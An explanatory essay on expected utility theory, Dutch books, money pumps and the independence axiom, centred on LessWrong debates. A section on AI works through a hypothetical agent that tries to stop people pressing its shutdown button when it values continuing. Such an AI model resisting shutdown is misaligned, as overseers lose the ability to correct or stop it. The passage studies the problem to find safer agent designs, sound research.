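# Closed Limelike Curves on decision theory and expected utility

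## What has Closed Limelike Curves written about decision theory, and what theory does it defend?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944 by deriving it from four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences. Critics have attacked the axioms ever since, including on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A writer there under the pseudonym Closed Limelike Curves defends the theory, sometimes brusquely, against people who want to give up one of its axioms.

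### The writings

The defence consists of one short post and a handful of comments under other people's posts. In the earliest comments, written before May 2024, Closed Limelike Curves objected to geometric rationality, Scott Garrabrant's proposal to combine several utility functions by a geometric rather than an arithmetic average. The short post followed in July 2024 in *Closed Limelike Curves's Shortform*, the author's page for brief notes, which LessWrong calls "quick takes". In it, Closed Limelike Curves complained about the state of Wikipedia's articles on decision theory. The replies turned into a dispute about what Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss, can prove about rationality.

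In 2026 Closed Limelike Curves replied to *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post in which Ihor urged readers to abandon expected utility theory. The reply accused Ihor of confusing the independence axiom with a similarly named condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Closed Limelike Curves took some of the blame for the confusion, having written misleading text on Wikipedia around 2022. Later that year Closed Limelike Curves returned to Garrabrant's proposal and argued that people should describe it as a rule for group decisions, not as a rival theory of rational preference.

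These writings respond to other people's arguments and don't develop a full theory. None of them sets out the axioms or proves anything. Closed Limelike Curves cites existing results by von Neumann and Morgenstern, the statistician Leonard Savage and the economist John Harsanyi. In the 2026 comment, the author alleges several further misunderstandings in Ihor's post but describes them only by type, and suggests that readers paste the post into Google's Gemini model to get the full list. Readers who want to check these claims have to work out most of the details themselves.

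Closed Limelike Curves is more broadly interested in voting and other collective decisions, and on the Effective Altruism Forum described social choice as the branch of economics that studies how to extend decision theory to society as a whole. This interest may explain why the author sharply distinguishes, in several comments, between what a person prefers and what a group's procedure selects.

Closed Limelike Curves writes about how an agent should value an action as a whole, once it knows which outcomes the action might bring and how probable each one is. Replying to confused readers under *On The Independence Axiom*, Ihor separated this question from that of how an agent should work out what its actions lead to. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory are rival answers to the latter question, and none of these writings compares them.

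### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery, in this theory, is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a certain outcome, which has probability 1. A lottery's prizes may also be lotteries, and the agent then multiplies out the probabilities until only ordinary outcomes are left. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem concerns an agent with preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists the theorem's four axioms.

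Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. An agent that meets both conditions can rank all lotteries from worst to best, possibly with ties.

Even this much is contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. On transitivity, it describes a car buyer who cares most about speed when comparing the first car with the second, about safety when comparing the second with the third, and about beauty when comparing the first with the third. Some philosophers see no reason why such a buyer's preferences should be transitive. John Broome replies that the desirability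 of a fully described car doesn't depend on which car it is compared with.

An agent satisfies continuity if, given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, there is some probability at which it is indifferent between getting the middling outcome for certain and a gamble between the other two. Such an agent treats no outcome as so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain. Many people balk at this because they would accept no chance of death for $10. The encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

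Independence is the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. Suppose a traveller would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok. A friend tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the traveller goes to Amsterdam; if it lands heads, they go to whichever of Cardiff and Bangkok they chose beforehand. Independence implies that they should choose Cardiff, even if the friend replaces Amsterdam with a week in hospital or a trip to the moon, because the tails outcome is the same whichever city they choose. Most of the theory's critics, including Ihor, object to this axiom.

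Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, a rule giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that quantity is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

In outline, the proof starts with the best and worst outcomes on the agent's list. By continuity, the agent finds every other outcome exactly as good as some gamble between those two. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, the agent does not mind swapping each prize in a lottery for its matching gamble. After all the swaps, only two prizes remain, and the overall chance of the best one is the sum of each original prize's probability times its utility, which is the formula above. Any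 two lotteries can therefore be compared by their chances of the best prize, and the agent chooses the one with the larger chance.

The preferences come first, and the numbers are derived from them. An agent doesn't need to have a utility function in mind or calculate anything, as long as its choices fit the pattern.

A worked case shows where the numbers come from. Suppose an agent may end up with nothing, $1 million or $5 million, and prefers more money to less. Give nothing a utility of 0 and $5 million a utility of 1. Then offer the agent $1 million for certain or a chance p of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. When p is close to 1 the agent gambles, and when p is close to 0 it takes the million. Suppose it is indifferent when p is 0.8. The two options must then have the same expected utility, so

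u($1 million) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

That one number determines choices the agent has not yet faced. If the agent is offered either a 40% chance of $1 million or a 30% chance of $5 million, the expected utilities are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so it should take the 40% chance of $1 million. The same answer follows without the formula. The agent regards $1 million as equal to an 80% chance of $5 million, so by independence it regards a 40% chance of $1 million as equal to a 32% chance of $5 million (40% of 80%), which is better than a 30% chance.

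The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 gives the three outcomes utilities of 5, 13 and 15. The two gambles then have expected utilities of 8.2 and 8.0, and the agent's choice is the same. This holds for any positive multiplier and any added constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units. Other changes can reverse the choice. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 0.64 and 1, which keeps the outcomes in the right order but gives the gambles expected utilities of 0.256 and 0.30, so the wrong one ranks higher. Economists call VNM utility cardinal because the relative sizes of the gaps carry information. For this agent, the step from nothing to $1 million is worth four times the step from $1 million to $5 million.

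The absolute size of the utility numbers has no meaning, and this limits comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two agents with identical preferences over every lottery might differ enormously in how much the prizes mean to them. The theorem gives no way to tell whether they do.

The theory also applies only to lotteries whose probabilities are given, as at a roulette table. A mountaineer wondering whether the weather will hold has to supply the probabilities. Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. He derived both a utility function for the agent's desires and a probability function for its beliefs from its preferences over actions whose results depend on how the world turns out. His axioms include a close relative of independence, the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two actions ignores any circumstances in which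 they have the same result. Closed Limelike Curves cites Savage's framework with approval, so the author seems to defend this broader version of the theory too.

### Expected money and expected utility

In the 2026 comment, Closed Limelike Curves complained that Wikipedia and other online resources on the subject keep making the same few errors, such as confusing expected value with expected utility. Expected value here means the average amount of money a gamble pays, so an 80% chance of $5 million has an expected value of $4 million. The agent in the example above values that gamble no more highly than a certain $1 million, and violates no axiom in doing so. An agent that cared only about average winnings would switch to the gamble at a 20% chance. Both agents maximise expected utility, but the cautious one's utility function flattens out as the sums grow, which is how the theory represents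 risk aversion.

So a sensible person's refusal of a bet with a good average payoff is no objection to expected utility theory. The objection is common, though, and repeated bets make it tempting. Consider a fair coin toss that adds 50% to a player's stake or removes 40% of it. Someone who stakes everything gains 5% per toss on average. But one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who keeps staking everything will almost certainly end up with almost nothing. The high average comes from a few extremely lucky runs. This is a good argument against maximising expected money, but not against maximising expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth. Someone doing that would stake only a quarter of their wealth on each toss and could expect it to grow.

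The complaint by Closed Limelike Curves applies to part of Ihor's *On The Independence Axiom*, though the comment does not say which part. Ihor is right to distinguish VNM utility from the merely ordinal kind that economists use to rank outcomes that involve no risk. Ihor is also right that the theory isn't justified just because it averages how much the agent values each outcome. VNM utilities are derived from choices between gambles, so they cannot be independent evidence that averaging is the correct way to choose. The complaint applies more to the post's later case for ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters that ranks gambles by the long-run growth of a single person's wealth. Much of the programme's appeal in the post comes from a contrast with averages of money. A commenter objected that an agent with logarithmic utility would make the same choices while satisfying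 every axiom, and Ihor replied that the choices differ when gains add up instead of multiplying.

### Describing choices and prescribing them

The other error on the author's list that affects the whole theory is confusing descriptive with prescriptive validity. A descriptive claim is about how people do choose, and experiments can refute it. A prescriptive, or normative, claim is about how they ought to choose. Finding that many people choose otherwise doesn't refute it, just as widespread mistakes in long division don't refute arithmetic. The VNM theorem establishes that satisfying the axioms is equivalent to maximising expected utility. It is neither a descriptive nor a prescriptive claim, because it doesn't establish whether anyone satisfies the axioms or should.

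Expected utility theory has been in difficulty as a description of human behaviour since 1953, when the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate independence. An agent that was indifferent at 0.8 in the example above and then took the 30% chance of $5 million would violate it in a similar way. Ihor accepts that this is a fact about behaviour and argues separately that the behaviour is rational. But the post also lists prospect theory and rank-dependent utility, two theories that relax independence, as signs that the axiom is too strong. Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that their inventors meant them as models of how people actually choose, which makes them poor evidence about how people should choose. Ihor answered that what matters is that so many research programmes converged on the same axiom. This does not fully answer the objection, because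 programmes that set out to fit the same human behaviour would be expected to converge whether or not that behaviour was sensible. Thornley did grant that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of rank-dependent theory as an account of how people should choose.

The descriptive reading also depends on what "preference" means. Many economists treat preferences as just patterns of choice, which makes completeness almost automatic, because a person who has to pick will pick something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, someone can choose without having judged either option better or the two equal, so completeness is a substantial requirement.

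Closed Limelike Curves defends expected utility theory as a standard of rationality. The fullest academic defence of the same kind is Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which argues that rationality requires following the axioms because agents who violate them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson finds compelling arguments of this kind for every axiom except continuity, for which the best available argument is almost compelling.

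*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people in AI safety often predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. That prediction could be false even if every axiom were a requirement of rationality, and Closed Limelike Curves does not make it in any of these comments.

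## Do Dutch books show that rational agents, including AI systems, must maximise expected utility?

In July 2024, Closed Limelike Curves wrote that Wikipedia's articles on the VNM theorem, Dutch books, money pumps and rational choice were "a horrific mess", with nothing tying them together, and urged LessWrong's readers to fix them. Closed Limelike Curves claimed that a typical Wikipedia article gets more hits in a day than all of an ordinary member's LessWrong posts ever will. One reader doubted this but agreed that Wikipedia pages get a lot of views. The essayist Gwern added that the article on expected value gets about 1,700 views a day, that Google shows its opening lines to people who never click through, and that developers train language models heavily on Wikipedia.

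If so, errors in these articles also spread widely, and a commenter with the username SCP found several. The article on Dutch books said the argument shows that rational agents must have preferences that fit the VNM axioms. The article on the VNM theorem said that people often justify the axioms, "apart from continuity", with the Dutch book theorems. Another article confused the independence axiom with the independence of irrelevant alternatives and gave a faulty formula for it.

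A second commenter replied that none of this looked recent. SCP then checked the edit history and traced three of the errors, including the one in the Dutch book article, to an account with the same username as the quick take's author, Closed Limelike Curves. Closed Limelike Curves told SCP to stop writing about the mistakes and fix them, then apologised for the tone and admitted to one substantial error, the confusion over independence, but conceded nothing about Dutch books.

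### Two ways to lose money for certain

Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. A bookmaker sells them two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Each price looks fair to the buyer, since a 60% chance of $1 is worth 60 cents on average. But the tickets cost $1.20 together and only one can pay out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If the buyer had been 40% confident in each outcome, the bookmaker would instead have bought both tickets from them for 80 cents and been certain to collect $1. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit unless the two figures add up to 100%.

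The Dutch book theorem generalises this. If an agent's degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability, someone can put together a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that guarantee it a loss.

The result assumes that a buyer who is 60% confident will be willing to pay 60 cents. Someone with the same beliefs who disliked gambling might never buy the tickets. SCP pointed out that the standard proof assumes something like expected utility to connect beliefs to bets. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for expected utility theory, because anyone who doubts the theory can reject that assumption.

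Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. They have an apple, and they will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one they like better. They swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. They end up with an apple again, but have lost three cents.

Nothing in this example is uncertain, so the trader's degrees of belief play no part in it. They lose money because they take each offer as it comes. Suppose they knew that three offers were coming and that a refusal would end the trading. They would foresee that if they took the banana, they would then swap it for the apple. Once they held the cherry, they would therefore be choosing between keeping it and ending up with the apple, and they would keep it. They would have paid one cent for a fruit they prefer to the one they started with, which they would not consider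 a loss. Gustafsson designs more elaborate money pumps to exploit people who look ahead in this way.

Someone can have either fault without the other. The person who is too confident about the weather may still rank fruit consistently, and the fruit trader's beliefs about rain may obey the probability axioms. So a proof that beliefs must obey those axioms doesn't show that preferences must obey the VNM axioms.

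### How much of the dispute is verbal

SCP's main point was that Dutch book and money pump arguments have different assumptions and different conclusions. SCP warned that a reader who finds the Dutch book argument convincing, and then reads on Wikipedia that it supports the VNM axioms, has been "duped". The second commenter answered that academics use "Dutch book" and "money pump" interchangeably, and quoted an Oxford reference work that gives one as another name for the other.

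Closed Limelike Curves defended the looser usage, arguing that a money pump is a Dutch book whose bets are all deterministic and that Savage had developed both sets of ideas in a single framework. Describing them together also made it easier to link Wikipedia's articles to one another.

The author's definition fits the fruit example well enough, since each swap is a bet with only one possible result. It is a worse fit for the usual money pump against people who violate independence, because that pump includes a chance event. In a footnote that SCP quoted, Gustafsson classifies the arguments the other way round, treating Dutch book arguments as money-pump arguments about degrees of belief. The choice of classification doesn't affect what each argument proves.

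The appeal to Savage doesn't fill the gap in the argument either. Savage started from axioms about preferences, but the Wikipedia articles needed to derive those axioms from the threat of a sure loss, which he did not do.

A commenter who broadly agreed with SCP thought the terminology was less clear-cut. The economist Menahem Yaari had written that an agent who violates expected utility theory is vulnerable to a "so-called Dutch book", so at least some specialists use the term for money pumps. This commenter would have called the Wikipedia claim misleading rather than false.

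SCP's correction is fair and right about the substance, though it requires only a change of label. SCP said that replacing "Dutch book theorems" with "money pump arguments" would have repaired the sentence about the VNM axioms. With that change, readers would also have known what kind of support to expect. The Dutch book theorem is a mathematical result, whereas a money-pump argument needs further, disputable assumptions about how an agent trades and plans.

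### The coherence argument about AI

Closed Limelike Curves drew no conclusion about AI agents from this, but other writers have used the same inference, from sure losses to expected utility, to predict how advanced AI will behave. In their coherence argument, they claim certain theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. They argue that highly capable agents won't do that, and so will act as expected utility maximisers.

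SCP remarked in 2024 that nobody outside LessWrong had heard of "coherence theorems", but the phrase has since spread a little. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) applies it to the VNM theorem and asks why anyone should expect agents to satisfy the axioms. Levine's answer is partly that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way round a cycle, so competition may gradually weed such agents out. Levine adds that developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward, but warns that a trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal.

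Like the fruit example, competition gives agents a reason to avoid cycles but no reason to satisfy the other axioms. The strength of this reason also depends on how often anyone offers an agent such a sequence of trades, since an inconsistency that nobody exploits does no harm. Levine claims only that competition "may" favour agents that are well modelled as maximising some objective, and concedes that exact expected utility maximisation would take unlimited computing power.

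The prediction matters for safety because it bears on whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI system. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses Elliott Thornley's theorem about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose an expected utility maximiser assigns a utility of 10 to carrying on and 6 to shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the agent does nothing. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. If trying to prevent a press cuts the chance of one to 10%, doing so has an expected utility of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, so the agent tries to prevent it. With the two utilities reversed, the agent would try to get itself shut down.

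Only an agent that values the two outcomes exactly equally has no reason to do either, and the slightest change in its prospects would make it prefer one. The theorem assumes that the agent has no intrinsic objection to tampering with the button, and some proposed solutions drop that assumption. Thornley's own solution drops completeness, which is why it matters whether capable agents must have complete preferences.

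### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviewed the results cited for the coherence argument and found that none of them proves the argument's opening claim. The VNM theorem and Savage's theorem do not concern dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem concerns sure losses, but it constrains only beliefs, as SCP later argued in discussing Wikipedia.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that rational agents must maximise expected utility. Under the theorem, a policy (a rule for acting on whatever the agent observes) is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that agents need such preferences.

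That leaves money pump arguments, which Thornley argued fail to establish completeness. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

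An agent like this can lose a dollar through trading. Suppose it starts with the egg and a dollar. It may trade both for the album, since it has no preference against doing so, and then trade the album for the egg alone for the same reason. But its preferences only permitted these trades, whereas the fruit trader wanted to make every swap.

Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. So after giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

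The rule also never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could cause trouble only if it excluded B for being worse than A and so made the agent take C, which is worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

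The problem with the argument for completeness also weakens Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms, because they assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The argument for continuity has a further weakness, because it doesn't involve a sure loss. It shows only that some agents who violate continuity would pay the same fixed price, say a penny, to avoid a 10% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one.

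### Can money pumps fill the gap?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied under the essay that the missing theorem was easy to supply. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny per trade to end up with what it started with. An agent that can't compare two goods won't object if someone swaps them in whichever direction completes a cycle. Yudkowsky argued that combining these points with the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem.

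Thornley answered that ruling out cycles isn't enough for transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C, which violates transitivity without creating a cycle. When swapping goods it can't compare, an agent that follows Thornley's rule will object as soon as a swap leaves it with something worse than what it gave up.

Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent that doesn't maximise expected utility and isn't dominated. Without one, he suggested, Thornley was merely pointing at a rock, which no one can exploit because it has no preferences. Another commenter proposed an agent that follows Thornley's rule and prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has at least as many of both. Nobody in the exchange showed how a rival expected utility maximiser would beat it.

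Another reader objected that an agent without complete preferences can avoid dominated strategies only with foresight and a special rule. Thornley agreed. He also allowed that people who built the most powerful agent they could, without understanding it precisely, might well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He was disputing the stronger claim that money pumps would lead a powerful agent to become one if it wasn't one already.

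In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) defended something close to that claim. Wentworth had previously argued that agents could have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, but he had changed his mind. In their example, John and David share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
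| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so as a pair they have incomplete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract under which each sometimes gives up his veto, with the probabilities set so that anchovy turns up as often as before. Suppose that mushroom becomes anchovy in a tenth of cases, and anchovy becomes pepperoni in another tenth. Overall, pepperoni replaces mushroom a tenth of the time, and each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them.

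The example depends on John and David looking far ahead when they sign the contract but considering only the next swap when they trade, which is a peculiar combination. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest that a designer or a training process might supply the foresight. That is possible, but then the pressure towards complete preferences comes from the agents' short-sighted trading. A pair that planned ahead could choose a better trading policy without the contract.

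SCP (Sami Petersen) had given a general version of this reply a year before the argument over Wikipedia. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) considers agents that choose between whole plans. Such an agent rules out every plan that is worse than another available plan, then picks any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that agents who reason backwards under this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Their preferences need not be complete, or even transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

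A subtler worry is that such an agent might come to behave as though its preferences were complete, because each choice rules out some later ones. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but the mule was free to choose either and has acquired no new preference. The case is harder when options appear that the agent had never considered, because its earlier choices can then settle some of its later ones. But Petersen proves that this has a permanent limit, set by the number of options the agent can't compare with one another.

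These proofs refute the claim that incomplete preferences inevitably lead to dominated strategies. They don't show that developers can train an agent to have such preferences, or that the agent would be useful. An agent with a preferential gap between shutting down and carrying on would have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button, even if its prospects improved slightly. But Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse, and that researchers can't judge whether this is worthwhile until they know more about when and why AI systems resist shutdown.

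Whether existing AI systems have complete preferences is partly a matter of measurement. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which derives utilities from language models' choices, calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. These conditions guarantee only that a model can rank its options, so researchers have to use lotteries to test whether it also maximises expected utility.

Developers can easily build in completeness by accident. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data they use to align AI with human values, because the people who supply it usually have to pick one of two options and can't say that they are incomparable. A forced choice between the egg and the album would hide a preferential gap in the same way. To find the gap, a researcher would have to add the dollar and see whether it made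 a difference.

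## Can a rational agent reject the independence axiom?

The argument over coherence mostly concerned completeness. *On The Independence Axiom*, the 2026 post by Ihor, instead argues against independence, the axiom that forces an agent to weight each outcome's utility by its probability. Ihor compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from his other postulates, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky dropped it and found a consistent geometry. Ihor thinks decision theory can drop independence just as safely. He argues that an agent can violate the axiom without becoming exploitable and often has good reason to, so people should give up expected utility theory as an account of humans, AI systems and any future superintelligence.

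### The Allais choices

In Maurice Allais's example, someone draws one ticket from a hundred, and four lotteries pay out according to its number.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, which is certain, over B. Many also choose D over C, since a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But A differs from B exactly as C differs from D. The pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair pay the same amount. Under independence, that column can't affect the choice, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

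No utility function fits the usual pattern. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, an expected utility maximiser prefers A to B only when

u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.89 × u($1 million),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million). That is also the condition for preferring C to D.

Suppose an agent with these preferences holds C. It prefers D, so it pays a dollar to swap. Someone then draws the ticket and announces only whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, D gives the agent ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million and one of winning nothing, while C would pay $1 million for certain. Like many people who choose A over B, the agent prefers the certain $1 million, so it pays another dollar to swap back. It ends up two dollars worse off than if it had kept C all along, or one dollar worse off if the number is above 11.

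This money pump assumes that the agent prefers a sure $1 million to ten chances in eleven of $5 million, which the Allais choices don't settle. If it has the opposite preference, the same trick works with the other pair. The agent pays to swap B for A, then pays to swap back when the number turns out to be 11 or lower. An agent that is indifferent between the two escapes both versions. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, uses a variant of independence that covers the Allais choices directly, and argues from fairly weak assumptions that those choices are irrational.

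An agent that looks ahead won't pay for C, then D, then C again, but *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump that works on it. Suppose the agent starts with D and knows that, if the number is 11 or lower, someone will offer to exchange D for a sure $1 million at no charge. It foresees that it would accept, so holding D amounts to holding C, which it likes less. If someone then offers to cancel the later exchange in return for a dollar, the agent pays, though it could have kept D for free by refusing both offers.

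The agent in this example pays to avoid a choice it would make with more information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any violation of independence will lead to aversion to information in some situation, so the problem is not specific to the Allais numbers.

### Keeping to a plan

Ihor thinks the best argument for independence is a result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that two conditions together imply the axiom. One is dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent carries out the plans it makes. The other is consequentialism, which here means that the agent's choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. This is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics.

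Ihor accepts the proof but points out that dynamic consistency alone protects an agent from money pumps, so the agent can give up consequentialism and independence together. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice: the agent chooses a whole plan in advance and carries it out even if it would choose differently on re-evaluating. In the example above, a resolute agent decides to keep D whatever happens. When the number turns out to be 11 or lower, it refuses the sure $1 million and takes its ten chances in eleven, so nobody can extract money from it. Ihor compares this to honouring a commitment that was worth making but has become a burden.

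The post originally offered another solution, sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what it will later want and plans accordingly. Elliott Thornley objected that such agents sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free, as the holder of D does by paying to cancel the exchange. Ihor agreed and added a correction, so the argument that an agent can safely drop independence now depends on resolute choice.

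### Two conditions with similar names

Closed Limelike Curves claimed in a comment that Ihor had confused VNM independence with the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). They said this "completely undermines your core argument" because the post had not refuted the "Dutch Book" (the money pump) for VNM independence. They didn't discuss resolute choice.

The two conditions are certainly different. Independence concerns how an agent ranks lotteries. For any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability p above 0,

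L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N.

IIA concerns what an agent picks from a menu. Write c(S) for the option it picks from menu S. Then

if c(S) = x, and a smaller menu T still contains x, then c(T) = x.

In the first condition, N is part of both lotteries, and the agent may end up with it. In the second, the agent turned down the extra options.

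An agent can satisfy IIA and violate independence. Suppose it ranks Allais's lotteries A, B, D, C, from best to worst, and always picks the highest-ranked one available. Removing a lottery it didn't pick never changes its choice, so it satisfies IIA. But it prefers A to B and D to C, which violates independence.

Satisfying independence while violating IIA requires an agent whose utilities depend on the menu. Suppose a diner gives apple pie a utility of 2, blueberry 1 and cherry 0, but apple and blueberry swap utilities when cherry pie is itself one of the options. The diner always maximises expected utility using whichever utilities apply. The diner therefore chooses apple over blueberry when those are the only options, but chooses blueberry when cherry is also offered, which violates IIA. Yet the diner's choices between any two lotteries over pies satisfy independence. Cherry has the lowest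 utility in both cases, so the diner rejects it whenever it is one of two options, and the original utilities apply to every other pair.

Ihor's argument is about independence. The passage that Closed Limelike Curves quoted describes a money pump against someone whose preference between two gambles depends on a component common to both, which violates independence. Ihor defines the axiom correctly in a note added after publication. When a reader brought up an example much like the diner's, Ihor answered that it was closer to IIA, and that independence was more like choosing between two set menus with the same dessert. The argument rests on Hammond's theorem, which is also about independence.

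The best evidence for the charge is that Ihor's post gives "of course irrelevant alternatives shouldn't matter!" as the raw intuition behind independence, which is the wrong intuition. But Ihor mentions it only to set it aside in favour of Hammond's argument, and the post's argument doesn't depend on it. Closed Limelike Curves is right that the money pump still works against many agents who violate independence, but Ihor claims only that resolute agents escape it.

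The author had reason to suspect this mistake, having admitted to it in the 2024 dispute about Wikipedia, while adding that the two conditions might yet turn out to be related. According to the 2026 comment, Closed Limelike Curves had edited the Wikipedia article on the VNM theorem around 2022 to describe independence as a probabilistic version of IIA, meaning only that both tell an agent to ignore details that obviously shouldn't matter. Several readers took this to mean that independence includes IIA, and a StackExchange answer added to the confusion. The author had since corrected both, but for a while they were among the first things people found when searching for the topic, and the author guesses that Ihor had read them.

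That account is a little generous. One of the errors SCP traced to the author's username stated without qualification that IIA is a VNM axiom. SCP also corrected someone elsewhere on LessWrong who wrote that Scott Garrabrant rejects IIA, when Garrabrant rejects independence.

The same mistake came up in a LessWrong exchange about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. One participant described a violation of the VNM axioms as sensitivity to unused alternatives. The other replied that independence is about lotteries with a shared part, and the first agreed, explaining that they had meant a background assumption of the VNM theorem. The theorem starts from a fixed ranking of lotteries, so how the agent ranks A against B can't depend on whether C is available. An agent that always picks the highest-ranked lottery available automatically satisfies IIA, ties aside. This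 probably helps explain why people keep mistaking IIA for one of the axioms.

### Thornley's objection to resolute choice

Thornley raised a more serious difficulty, taken from Gustafsson's book. Suppose the resolute agent has heard that the number is 11 or lower, and someone offers it a sure $1 million for D. If it still prefers the $1 million, it acts against its own preference by refusing. If making the plan has changed its preference, so that it would now rather gamble, it escapes the pump by giving up one of the preferences that made it vulnerable, which does not defend the original preferences.

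The obvious answer is that the agent does better by being resolute. An agent that looks ahead but can't trust itself to refuse the $1 million pays a dollar to cancel the offer, whereas a resolute one keeps D for free. A commenter gave a more dramatic case, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the traveller will pay on reaching the city. A traveller who considers only what can still happen won't pay once safe, so the driver leaves them behind. Such a traveller would gladly become someone who pays, if they could.

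Gustafsson allows that this may be a good reason for adopting a plan. But by the time the agent wants to abandon the plan, the alternative is a sure $1 million, which it prefers, rather than what it would have had without a plan. The agent also can't simply decide to make itself unable to deviate, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, because that would be a further option that the original problem doesn't include. If it did, the exploiter could make that option expensive.

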